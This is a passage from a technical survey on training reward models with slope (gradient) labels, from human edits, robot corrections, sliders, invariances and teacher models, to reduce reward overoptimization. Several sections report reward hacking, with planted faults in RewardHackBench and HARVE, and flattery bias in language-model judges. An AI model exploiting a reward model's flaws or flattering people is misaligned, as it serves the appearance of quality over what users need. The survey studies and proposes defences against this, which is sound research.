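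Ordinary comparisons are already noisy. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Kreutzer and colleagues that people compare translations less reliably than they rate them on a five-point scale. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared pairs of long answers to difficult questions. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they chose each side about equally often, any two of them agreed roughly 73% of the time. A difference of about 1.7 in log-odds between the answers in every pair would produce that much agreement, so a difference of 0.1 is far smaller than what these annotators usually had to detect.

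However, the answers in those pairs differed in many ways. CH-Wang and colleagues say part of the noise arises because one answer is rarely better in every respect. Two versions that differ in a single sentence share everything else, so an annotator's uncertainty about the shared text affects both equally and cancels out. Suppose an annotator's impression of each answer is its quality plus some random error. If the errors for the two versions have a correlation of 0.99 instead of zero, the error in their difference is a tenth as large. A difference in quality that would have changed the log-odds of the annotator's choice by 0.1 then changes them by about 1.0, and the number of judgments needed falls from 1,600 to fewer than 20.

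This would make the sign of a slope easier to measure but distort its size. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes the same amount of noise in every pair. A reward model trained on a mixture of edited and ordinary pairs would therefore assign a reward difference of 1.0 to a 73% win rate in both, overstating the edited feature's importance tenfold. For example, if annotators reliably prefer the version without a misplaced comma, the reward model may learn to give comma placement more weight than factual accuracy.

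One way to recover the size is to ask people for it. Ou and colleagues tested six ways of collecting opinions with 360 people, who judged text summaries and colour adjustments to images. They recommend showing several options together and letting people rank them, with gaps to indicate how much better one is than the next. People can also declare a tie or answer "I don't know", which is useful for near-identical outputs because forcing people to choose when they have no preference would add noise.

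### Edits that improve an output

A user who fixes a draft provides a comparison without extra labelling work and chooses the direction of the change. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) built a learning method on such corrections in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. The system proposes an output, and the user returns an improved one, which need not be the best possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights are its slopes. The system updates them by adding the features of the user's version and subtracting those of its own.

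In an earlier example, the true reward was 2 × detail − length, but a surrogate trained on answers with equal amounts of detail and length gave each a weight of 0.5. If the surrogate proposes a long answer and the user cuts one unit of length, the weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5). This single edit corrects the sign of the length slope but not its size.

Learning can succeed without the size. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds, the average shortfall from the best possible output is at most

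2R‖w‖/(α√T),

where w is the vector of true weights, R limits the length of the feature vectors, and each edit achieves at least a fraction α of the available improvement. An extra term allows for edits that achieve less or make things worse. The system doesn't need to know α, but if users fix only a tenth of what is wrong, the bound is ten times as large as with perfect corrections.

They also used the web searches of 16 students to check whether such feedback points in the right direction. Independent assessors judged that moving the results a student clicked to the top of the list improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%. About one in seven of the changes that affected ranking quality therefore had the wrong sign.

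Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. An expert model stood in for the user and supplied answers chosen to be only slightly better than the policy's own. GPT-4 judged the resulting summarization policy better than the original model 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a policy trained on comparisons between two of its own answers. For a helpful assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. Training on improvements also gave more true reward at the same KL distance, which is the comparison that matters most for overoptimization. The method still worked when more than a third of the supposed improvements in the summarization task were worse than the originals.

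However, the benefit may not come from learning slopes. The improved answers came from the expert, so they could contain text that the policy would not have written, while both answers in the ordinary comparisons came from the policy. The expert also kept giving feedback on the policy's answers as the policy changed, similar to the repeated labelling of Wolf and colleagues. And because the expert supplied both the feedback and the measure of true reward, the experiment could not reveal mistakes that a real user makes consistently.

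Measuring how much an edit helps is harder than collecting it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses each edit as a text to imitate, as a preference for the new version, and as a penalty equal to the number of changes the user made. In tests with simulated users, combining policies trained in these different ways worked better than relying on one kind of feedback. The penalty roughly measures the size of the edit, but not the slope, which is the gain in quality divided by the distance moved. Changing one word can correct an answer, while reformatting a list can change dozens of tokens for little benefit.

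The theory of Misra and colleagues suggests a way to measure the gain. They assume that if B is k times as likely as A under the ideal policy, users turn A into B k times as often as they turn B into A. If people shown A changed it to B 2.7 times as often as people shown B changed it to A, the Bradley-Terry difference between A and B would be 1.0. People hardly ever make exactly the same edit twice, so a developer would have to group similar edits, such as all those that remove an apology.

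Edits also depend on the draft. *StalePO* (2026) examines 24,220 English-to-Hindi translations that people produced by correcting an older system's output. The corrected texts differed from the old drafts by about 43 edits per 100 words, and from a newer model's translations by about 52. People had repaired the drafts instead of starting again, so their corrections are more informative about slopes near the old system's output than near a new policy's. But 43 edits per 100 words is still a large step. Scoring translation systems by similarity to the corrected texts also ranked better translations below worse ones.

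An editor knows which version is supposed to be better, and Berger and colleagues see this as a way around unreliable comparisons. Others might not agree with the editor, but *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) provides some evidence that they would. It trained reward models for writing quality on preferences implied by expert edits, and their scores agreed with the judgments of professional writers. Existing reward models did little better than chance on its benchmark.

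### Marks on words and image regions

Marking a fault takes less effort than fixing it. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators highlighted the phrases they liked or disliked in each answer and ticked reasons. They marked 4.7 disliked phrases per answer on average. They took 419 seconds to compare two answers and 455 seconds to compare and mark them, 9% longer, because they spent most of the time reading.

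A mark shows where some change would help, but not which change or how much it would help. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore asked the language model that wrote each answer to fix the disliked phrases one at a time, from left to right. They treated each new version as better than the one before and trained the model on the resulting pairs. The table compares the results on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

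| Training pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate answers, ranked by annotators | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first phrase fixed | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and all phrases fixed | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive versions, same number of pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive versions, all pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

Fixing one phrase produced more useful pairs than ranking two separate answers, though there are too few human ratings to be sure. With equal numbers of pairs, successive versions and complete rewrites scored about the same, so smaller edits did not do better than larger ones. Fixing only the first disliked phrase did worse than fixing phrases throughout the answer, probably because later edits cover different kinds of faults, and so more directions.

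No annotator checked that each fix was an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how much a revision helps, and that some intermediate versions may be worse than the original because they mix two styles. Training with DPO on pairs of successive versions sometimes failed catastrophically, so they used a related method better suited to pairs this similar.

Annotators rarely mark the same words. Agreement on exact phrases was negligible in this study, but the annotators were not asked to mark every fault, so leaving a phrase unmarked did not mean they thought it was correct. Annotators agree more on coarser locations. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) also reports low agreement on exact boundaries, but two annotators agreed 83% of the time on whether a sentence fragment contained one type of error, and 92%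 of the time on whether a whole sentence contained another. They agreed 85% of the time on whether an answer left out relevant information. These percentages partly reflect chance. Annotators called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people answering at random in that proportion would agree 62.5% of the time. Corrected for this, 85% agreement is a kappa of about 0.6.

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), annotators click on flaws in an image and on parts that don't match the prompt. Each click covers a disc with a radius of a twentieth of the image's height. In a 512 × 512 image, that is about 0.8% of the area, or 6,200 of the 786,432 colour values. A click on a malformed hand therefore narrows down which values need changing, but doesn't show how to change them. The annotators also mark the words in the prompt that the image fails to match, which gives a better idea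 of how the image should change.

### Pushing a robot in the right direction

The closest human counterpart to a gradient comes from robotics, where a person can push a robot's arm toward where it should go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats a push as information about the reward. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and compares features of the original and bent paths, such as height above the table. It then updates its weights with the same rule that Shivaswamy and Joachims use, treating the bent path as the user's improved version.

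In a study, ten people used less force and less time to correct a robot that learned in this way than one that returned to its original plan after each push. But a push can have unintended effects. Someone who pushes a cup toward the table may also tilt it. If height changes by 0.5 and tilt by 0.2, the rule treats both changes as intentional.

Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version that updates only the feature that changed most. Twelve people corrected the robot with each version. When both height and tilt needed correcting, learning one feature at a time brought the weights closer to the right ones. When only height was wrong, the results were mixed, and the robot learned the height preference less accurately. The one-feature version made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. People knew the desired motion in advance, so the errors came from how they pushed and how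 the robot interpreted the pushes, not from disagreement about the goal.

The size of a push is also unreliable. In the answer-length example, suppose a draft has 280 words and the best length is 300. The instruction "longer" is correct, but while adding 10 words helps, adding 50 makes the answer worse than before. The closer the draft is to the best length, the smaller a helpful change has to be.

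Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, use only this direction. They assume that a correction a satisfies

−∇J · a > 0,

where J is the cost that the person wants the robot to minimize. A correction is therefore the sign of a slope in one direction. Because J depends linearly on unknown weights, each correction rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. The robot picks a new guess from inside the remaining region, plans a new motion and waits for another correction.

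Enough answers that each give only a direction can together determine an amount. If the best length is between 0 and 1,000 words, asking "longer or shorter?" at the middle of the remaining range narrows it to about 8 words after seven correct answers. This requires choosing each question based on the previous answers, which a fixed dataset does not allow. A wrong answer can also permanently exclude the true optimum, so Jin and colleagues allow the robot to average several corrections before each update.

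They compared their method with one that also uses the size of corrections. In simulation, 17 people played two games, guiding a robot arm around an obstacle and flying a drone through a gate. Using directions alone raised the success rate from 80% to 98% in the arm game and from 82% to 94% in the drone game. Successful rounds took between three and four corrections on average, instead of 11 or 12. The comparison may exaggerate the problem with using sizes, because players indicated size by how long they held down a key. The robots also had only five or seven weights to learn. A reward model has billions of parameters, and no practical algorithm could keep track of the region that remains.

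### Sliders and trade-offs

A slider lets a person search a whole line of outputs for the best one. *Computational Design with Crowds* (2020) describes a method in which the slider runs between two designs in a space of settings, such as an image's brightness and contrast, and the person stops at the best point. If that point is between the ends, the slope of quality along the line is zero there, so the label gives the slope's size. If the person stops at an end, the label gives only the slope's sign, since quality might keep rising beyond it.

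People can't find the peak exactly because quality barely changes near it. In the answer-length example, someone who can't notice a difference of less than 0.1 could stop up to 32 words from the peak, where the slope is as large as 0.6 instead of zero. This error is about the same size as the typical error of the best estimate from 100 small comparisons, but it comes from a single, longer task. The choice also implies that the chosen point is better than the rest of the line, which helps an optimizer that compares scores.

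Covering many settings takes many sliders. According to *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025), the user study of the slider method was limited to six settings and relied on data from crowd workers. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) replaces the slider's line with a plane, which people explore as a grid of pictures they can zoom into. If the point they pick as best lies inside the plane, it gives two zero slopes, one along each of the plane's directions. In simulations, this method found good designs in fewer rounds than the slider did.

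Trade-offs also give zero slopes. If a reader would accept at most two extra units of length in return for one extra unit of detail, then quality doesn't change along that combined direction. The slope for detail must therefore be twice the slope for length, with the opposite sign. This fixes the ratio of the two slopes but not their size. Finding their size takes a comparison with a known win rate.

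Market researchers estimate such trade-offs through conjoint analysis. They describe products by attributes such as price, weight and battery life, vary several at once, and fit a weight for each attribute to people's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each weight is a slope in log-odds. If there are eight attributes and every pair differs in all of them, each judgment helps estimate all eight weights. Reaching a given accuracy then takes about an eighth as many judgments as testing one attribute at a time, provided the overall differences in quality stay moderate.

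The saving depends on people being able to weigh eight differences at once, and they lose the advantage of focusing on one. The usual analysis also assumes that each attribute has the same slope everywhere, but extra length helps at 200 words and hurts at 400. People may also want different things. If one reader's slope for length is −1 and another's is 3, the average is 1, and a reward model that learns this average will reward longer answers for both.

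### Critiques as directions

A written critique such as "too long" or "explain the second step" gives a direction and the sign of the slope along it, but not the slope's size. It can also reveal a direction the developer had not thought to test. Someone has to turn the critique into a revised answer before a reward model can learn from it as a comparison.

*HelpSteer3* (2025) separates these jobs, with some annotators writing feedback on an answer and others editing the answer to address it. The paper favors feedback from three people because different people notice different faults, even when they rate the answer about equally helpful. People can therefore agree on an answer's value without agreeing on its slopes. Two critics who each give an essay 3 out of 5 may want opposite changes to its length, or one may object to the length and the other to the tone. In the second case the critiques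 are compatible, and collecting both gives information about slopes in more directions.

Critiques from ordinary conversations seem less dependable. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched chatbot logs for complaints and requests for clarification. Training on what users had asked for, as well as whether they were satisfied, helped with short benchmark questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *Text2Grad* (2025) makes critiques more precise by pairing each one with up to two phrases that improve a summary and up to two that harm it. But GPT-4o writes these annotations, so they reflect its judgments of summary quality and may repeat its biases.

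### Training on the inferred slopes

For text, a developer can use edited pairs directly in the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. For outputs that vary continuously, such as images and robot motions, a developer can also train the reward model's slopes. If a person indicates that a small move v improves the output, the penalty −log σ(∇r · v), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, pushes the slope in that direction upward. For a slider choice or a trade-off, the appropriate penalty is (∇r · v)², which pushes the slope toward zero. Zero-slope labels need to be combined with ordinary comparisons, because a reward model could satisfy all of them by giving every output the same score.

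*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) trains classifiers in a similar way, using pairs of examples such as a text and a version that a person edited until its correct label changed. An extra loss term penalizes the cosine distance between the classifier's gradient and the direction from one example to the other.

This penalty would be too strict for a reward model. If an edit improves an answer, the reward has a positive slope along the edit's direction, but its gradient need not point exactly that way. For example, if the true reward is 2 × detail − length, its gradient is (2, −1), while a user's edit that adds only detail has direction (1, 0). A correct reward model then has a cosine distance of 0.11, while one that ignores length has a distance of zero. Training on such edits would push the reward model to ignore length, and an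 optimizer could then add length without lowering the predicted reward. Penalizing only the slope along the edit avoids this, because the model can still learn the slope for length from edits that change length.

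## Slopes from known invariances and from teacher models

Developers can get some slopes without asking a person about each one. If a developer knows that adding bullet points shouldn't change an answer's score, the slope in that direction is zero for every answer in the dataset. If the developer has a larger reward model, they can calculate its slopes exactly. Both kinds of label are plentiful, so the main concern is whether they are correct.

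### Tangent Prop

A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a slight rotation, so rotating it shouldn't change a digit classifier's output. In the early 1990s, Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, turned facts like this into slope labels. They rotated each training image by a tiny angle, subtracted the original image pixel by pixel, and divided by the angle. The result is the tangent vector v, the direction in which the image moves as it starts to rotate. For a network m with one output, Tangent Prop adds this penalty to the usual loss:

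μ(∇m(x) · v − k)²,

where k is the desired slope along v and μ is a weight. For an invariance, k is zero.

An alternative is to add rotated copies of each image to the training data. Simard and colleagues compared the two approaches on a function of one variable with three flat stretches. Training with altered copies took about 8,000 passes through the data to converge, while Tangent Prop took 1,300. Each Tangent Prop pass was also faster, making it about ten times faster overall. Training on copies is slow because they are almost identical to the originals. The only way to emphasize the invariance more strongly is to distort the copies further, but a large enough distortion changes the right answer.

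Requiring a slope to be zero can determine weights that the training data don't. In the earlier example with a true reward of 2 × detail − length, the surrogate gave detail and length a weight of 0.5 each because they were equal in every training answer. Requiring length to have no effect changes the weights to 1 and 0, which fit the data just as well. This requirement is not quite correct, since length lowers the true reward, but adding length no longer raises the surrogate's score.

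### Pairs that differ in one respect

Text can't be rotated by a tiny angle as an image can, so reward-model researchers use pairs of answers that differ only in something irrelevant and label them as ties. The penalty for a tie is the average of the Bradley-Terry penalties for each possible winner. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, this average is log(2 cosh(Δ/2)), or about 0.69 + Δ²/8 when Δ is small. Training on ties therefore penalizes the squared difference in score, much as Tangent Prop penalizes the squared slope.

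Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine ties with pairs that have a known winner. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite an answer to be better or worse in just one of them. These pairs give the sign of the slope along that attribute. To make ties, Crome attaches two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so any preference between them must come from length, style or something else that shouldn't count. Nobody has to list these irrelevant features in advance.

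A tie of this kind sets the slope to zero for the wrong question, and the method relies on the network generalizing to the right one. This seems to work, since Srivastava and colleagues tried several ways of making ties and all of them did better than using only the pairs with a known winner.

Crome raised the average accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, a 2024 method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions, and it did slightly worse than RRM on the hardest chat questions. With a reward model that compares two answers directly, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

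Srivastava and colleagues also optimized against their reward models with best-of-n sampling. For 2,985 prompts, GPT-4 compared the answer Crome chose with the one an ordinary reward model chose.

| Answers sampled | Crome's choice wins | Ordinary model's choice wins | Ties | Crome's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
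| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome wins more often as n grows. The researchers take this as a sign that it resists the rare flaws that turn up in large samples. But ties also become less common, so the ordinary model wins more often too, and Crome's share of the wins stays at about two thirds. That share should have risen if the ordinary model had begun to overoptimize while Crome had not. Choosing the best of 32 answers is also mild optimization, with a KL distance of at most 2.5.

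A safety test gives better evidence. With Crome, best-of-n sampling selected fewer responses that complied with harmful requests than it did with the other reward models, and the gap widened as n increased. The refusal rate on harmless requests stayed similar. Srivastava and colleagues did not report reinforcement learning against any of these models.

Crome's training data also contain another model's judgment about what matters, because Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the pairs in the main experiments. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 percentage points in the version that compares answers directly. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the strength of the model that writes the pairs.

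Altered answers can also help identify which human comparisons to trust. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies simple rules that change an answer's formatting, wordiness or tone, and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. A comparison gets less weight if the lead depends on these details. For example, if the preferred answer leads by 1.0 and the lead drops to 0.4 after its formatting is simplified, the comparison's weight falls from 1 to 0.4.

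On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates substance from style, DynaCF raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%. That is a large gain, but it only matches random guessing. When the researchers measured sensitivity once, before training, and kept the same weights throughout, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell below that of ordinary training. A reward model's slopes change as it learns, so old measurements can point to the wrong comparisons. The researchers tested only accuracy and did not optimize anything against the reward models.

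### When zero is the wrong slope

Developers can be mistaken about what people consider irrelevant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

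Across all the models tested, including general-purpose language models used as judges, the model's choice differed from the majority's 39% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. But the reward models favored answers with lists about as often as people did, so setting the slope for lists to zero would have made them less accurate.

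Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer also had one of the five features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for flattery. The base models had not overrated lists or flattery, and the researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection. With 100 pairs per feature, though, the changes for length, lists and flattery could be noise.

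Wrongly setting a slope to zero can create a new way to exploit the reward model. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 × detail + 0.5 × length, perhaps because readers want full explanations, but the developer assumes that length has no effect. If detail and length were equal in the training answers, the reward model learns a weight of 1 for detail and 0 for length. An optimizer will cut two units of length to gain one unit of detail, which lowers the true reward by 0.5.

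People can help decide which slopes to set to zero by explaining their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains reward models on comparisons that come with a reason, which ties the reward to the feature the person had in mind. With 2,000 comparisons, accuracy reached 91.3% on a task outside the training distribution, while the baselines improved only slightly with more data. Giving a reason takes an annotator some effort, but it can rule out many irrelevant features at once.

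### Editing the last layer

A typical reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a hidden state h, and its final layer computes the score w · h, where w is a vector of weights. The slope of the score along any direction v in the space of hidden states is therefore w · v, which is the same for every answer. Editing w by hand changes that slope for all of them, without any training.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, use this to make reward models less sensitive to known hacks. They start with matched pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one, which has a similar length and style but contains a planted fault. From these they take the pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked answer. The average change in hidden state from the good answer to the hacked one, rescaled to length 1, gives the direction v. HARVE then replaces w with

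w − α(w · v)v,

where α is the strength of the edit. With α = 1, the slope along v becomes exactly zero. If there are several kinds of hack, HARVE removes sensitivity to all their directions together.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, for accuracy and polish, and w = (1, 2). If hacked answers are less accurate but more polished, with v = (−0.6, 0.8), the slope along v is 1, so the model scores the hacked answer higher. Setting α = 1 changes w to (1.6, 1.2) and the slope to zero. The two answers then get the same score, but the true slope is negative because the hacked answer is worse. With α = 1.25, w is (1.75, 1) and the good answer scores 0.25 higher. This may be why the best values of α, which the researchers chose separately for each model, ranged from 1.1 to 2.5.

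An optimizer could still exploit this model. Adding polish alone raises the score, even if readers don't care about polish. A more lopsided version of the original hack also raises the score, since giving up one unit of accuracy for two units of polish gains 0.25.

To test the method, the researchers built RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of good and faulty answers covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers for these pairs, and GPT-5-mini made the faulty versions by introducing one fault into each, such as a missing caveat. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark. Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. One of them did so in only 21% of the pairs where the fault was a missing caveat.

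For each reward model, the researchers targeted the three or four professional patterns it handled worst. HARVE raised accuracy on those patterns by more than 20 percentage points on average. This was more than 13 points better than fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data. On the patterns it did not target, accuracy rose by about 1 point on average and fell for three of the eight models. HARVE removed three or four directions from a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it mostly left unlisted hacks unaffected.

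Removing a general style direction, estimated from the difference between long and short good answers, lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing the full hacking directions one pattern at a time raised it by 16.7 points. The hacks combined style with a specific fault, so removing style alone left the fault in place.

HARVE changes the scores themselves, so it could help with best-of-n sampling and policy gradients as well as with methods that follow the reward model's slope. It is still unknown whether HARVE delays overoptimization, because the researchers did not optimize anything against the edited models.

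### Copying a teacher's slopes

Known invariances give slopes in only a few directions, but a larger reward model can supply them in every direction. When Czarnecki and colleagues distilled Atari policies, they trained a small network (the student) to match the slopes as well as the outputs of a larger one (the teacher).

Srivinas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that this is closely related to ordinary distillation on noisy inputs. If T is the teacher, S the student and ξ random noise with standard deviation σ in each direction, then for small σ

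average of (T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ))² ≈ (T(x) − S(x))² + σ²‖∇T(x) − ∇S(x)‖².

The approximation ignores curvature, but it means a developer can teach slopes without computing them, by having the teacher score slightly altered inputs. Human labels are too noisy for this, but a teacher's scores have no random noise, so two scores are enough to estimate a slope in one direction. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) conjectures that altering inputs in directions chosen with the teacher's gradient takes fewer samples than altering them at random.

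Srinivas and Fleuret tested slope matching on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The teacher had trained on all the training images, while the student trained on only some of them. The table shows the student's accuracy on test images.

| Training images per class | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's outputs and slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 27.0% | 33.4% |
| 10 | 33.9% | 39.6% |
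| 50 | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| 500 (all) | 56.7% | 54.6% |

Adding slopes helped almost as much as doubling the number of images when there were five images per class, but it made the results worse when all the data was used. The student had only four layers, compared with the teacher's nine, so it may have been too small to match both outputs and slopes closely.

In a separate experiment with a 34-layer teacher, training to match slopes at late layers barely reduced the slope error, while matching them at early layers reduced it by 26%. Large reward models have dozens of layers, so matching the slope of the final score might be similarly difficult.

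Research on adversarial attacks comes closest to a test under optimization. An attacker searches for a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it, often by following the classifier's slopes. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, found direct slope matching ineffective, so they matched differences in output instead. Their loss compares the student's S(x + δ) − S(x − δ) with the teacher's T(x + δ) − T(x − δ), where δ is the change an attacker would make.

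On CIFAR-100, this raised the best existing kind of student's accuracy under attack from 28.1% to 30.3%, and its accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 64.4%. The cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's gradients rose from 0.57 to 0.64, and across many students, those with gradients closer to the teacher's tended to be more robust. This suggests that copying good slopes can make a model harder to exploit. But the attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so the attacked images stayed much closer to the data than a heavily optimized policy's outputs would. The teachers had also been trained to resist attacks, so their slopes were unusually reliable.

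The nearest experiment in language is *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Li and Sun, 2022), which distilled a 12-layer text classifier into a 6-layer one. Wang and colleagues gave the student the teacher's word embeddings and froze them so that the two models' slopes would be comparable. They also turned off dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's numbers to zero during training, because it biases the slopes. For example, if f(x) = x² and dropout zeroes the input 10% of the time and divides it by 0.9 otherwise, the average slope at x = 1 is 2.22 instead of 2.

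Matching slopes raised the student's average score on five language tests from 83.1 to 83.7, compared with 85.0 for the teacher. It had a much larger effect on which words influenced the student's output. On a sentiment test, the correlation between the student's and teacher's word importance rose from 0.31 to 0.54. Even without slope matching, the student's outputs agreed with the teacher's about 94% of the time, so two models can give nearly the same answers while relying on quite different words. An optimizer could exploit those differences, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

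### Inherited mistakes

A student that copies its teacher perfectly is as exploitable as the teacher. The student's slope error is at most the teacher's slope error plus the mismatch between the two models, and distillation reduces only the mismatch. Suppose the true slope for flattery is −0.5, the teacher's is 1, and the student's is 0.3. Matching the teacher would raise the student's error from 0.8 to 1.5.

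Language models used as judges seem to have this flaw. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made to isolate flattery, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, while the judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. A reward model that learned its slopes from those judges would learn to reward flattery.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a student can closely copy a teacher's bad preference, although the student in this case is a policy, not a reward model. The student writes answers and learns from a teacher model's ratings of them. Accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points with a teacher that rated correct and shorter answers higher. Another teacher gave higher ratings to overlong, repetitive answers, and its student collapsed into producing them.

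A developer who knows about a flaw in the teacher could correct it before distillation, for example with an edit like HARVE's, but unknown flaws would still pass to the student. The developer could also skip distillation and optimize against the teacher directly. Distillation is therefore worthwhile mainly when the teacher is too slow to score every answer or, like the reasoning judge behind Z-Reward, has no usable gradient.

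### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language reward model on slope labels and then measured overoptimization. Crome comes closest if tied pairs count as slope labels, but its best-of-n test stops at 32 answers, and Crome was trained on more data than the ordinary model it beat.

The gold-model method of Gao and colleagues would allow a direct test. The gold model is a neural network, so a researcher can compute its gradient as well as its score, and its slopes are correct by definition. A small reward model usually has shorter embeddings than a 6-billion-parameter gold model, so it can't copy the gold model's embedding gradient directly. It can instead learn from differences in gold score between an answer and an edited version.

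A fair test would give each method the same number of labels. With a budget of 20,000, for example, a researcher could train four reward models:

| Reward model | Ordinary comparisons | Slope labels |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | 20,000 | None |
| Values plus slopes | 10,000 | 10,000 comparisons with an edited version |
| Half the budget | 10,000 | None |
| Best case | 10,000 | Exact score differences for many edits of each answer |

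Comparing the first two shows whether slope labels are a better use of the budget. The third shows whether they add anything, and the fourth shows how much they could add if they took no effort to collect. If peak true reward grows with √log M, as Aouad and colleagues found, cutting 20,000 ordinary comparisons to 10,000 lowers the peak by only about 4%, so slope labels would only have to make up that 4% to break even. A difference this small is hard to detect, so the researcher would need to repeat the experiment many times.

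The labels should include random mistakes. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better. Labeling this way would make tiny edits look far more useful than they are, because a single label would show the sign of any difference, however small. Drawing each label at random, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, would make small differences as hard to detect as they are for people.

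The researcher would then optimize against each reward model with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning, and plot the gold score against KL distance. The results that matter are the peak gold score and the KL distance at which it occurs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) instead describes the degree of overoptimization as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. That gap could mislead here, because it can grow while true reward is still rising, and because training on near-ties may shrink all of a reward model's scores without making it more accurate.

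Adding an optimizer that uses the reward model's gradient to propose word changes would show whether slope labels help only when the optimizer uses that gradient. The researcher could also simulate annotators' bias by adding a bonus for flattery to the gold score when making the labels, but not when measuring true reward. If true reward then peaked earlier with slope labels than without them, the reward model would be learning that bias more efficiently from the slope labels.

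## Flatter reward models and other remedies compared

Slope labels would have to compete with other remedies for overoptimization as well as with ordinary comparisons. Several of these remedies also act on gradients, so they are easy to confuse with slope training. But they push some gradient toward zero rather than toward its correct value, so they need no slope labels.

### Small slopes and right slopes

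An input-gradient penalty adds

λ‖∇m(x)‖²

to the loss at each training input, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This is the slope term of Sobolev training with zero in place of the true gradient, and *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) lists the two methods as uses of the same computation. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the penalty to work by Drucker and LeCun in the early 1990s. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimates it from two nearby inputs, which takes only two ordinary backward passes. A Lipschitz limit is stricter, because it caps how much the score may change per unit of distance between any two inputs.

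Neither method corrects the direction of a slope. If the true reward is x, a reward model of −0.01x is almost flat but still slopes the wrong way. Multiplying every score by 0.1 makes all the slopes ten times smaller, but best-of-n sampling still picks the same answers. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, this scaling has the same effect as making the penalty ten times stronger.

The penalty can even favour the wrong model. In the earlier example with detail and length, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training answers. The penalty favours the misleading weights of 0.5 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5, over the true weights of 2 and −1, whose squares add up to 5.

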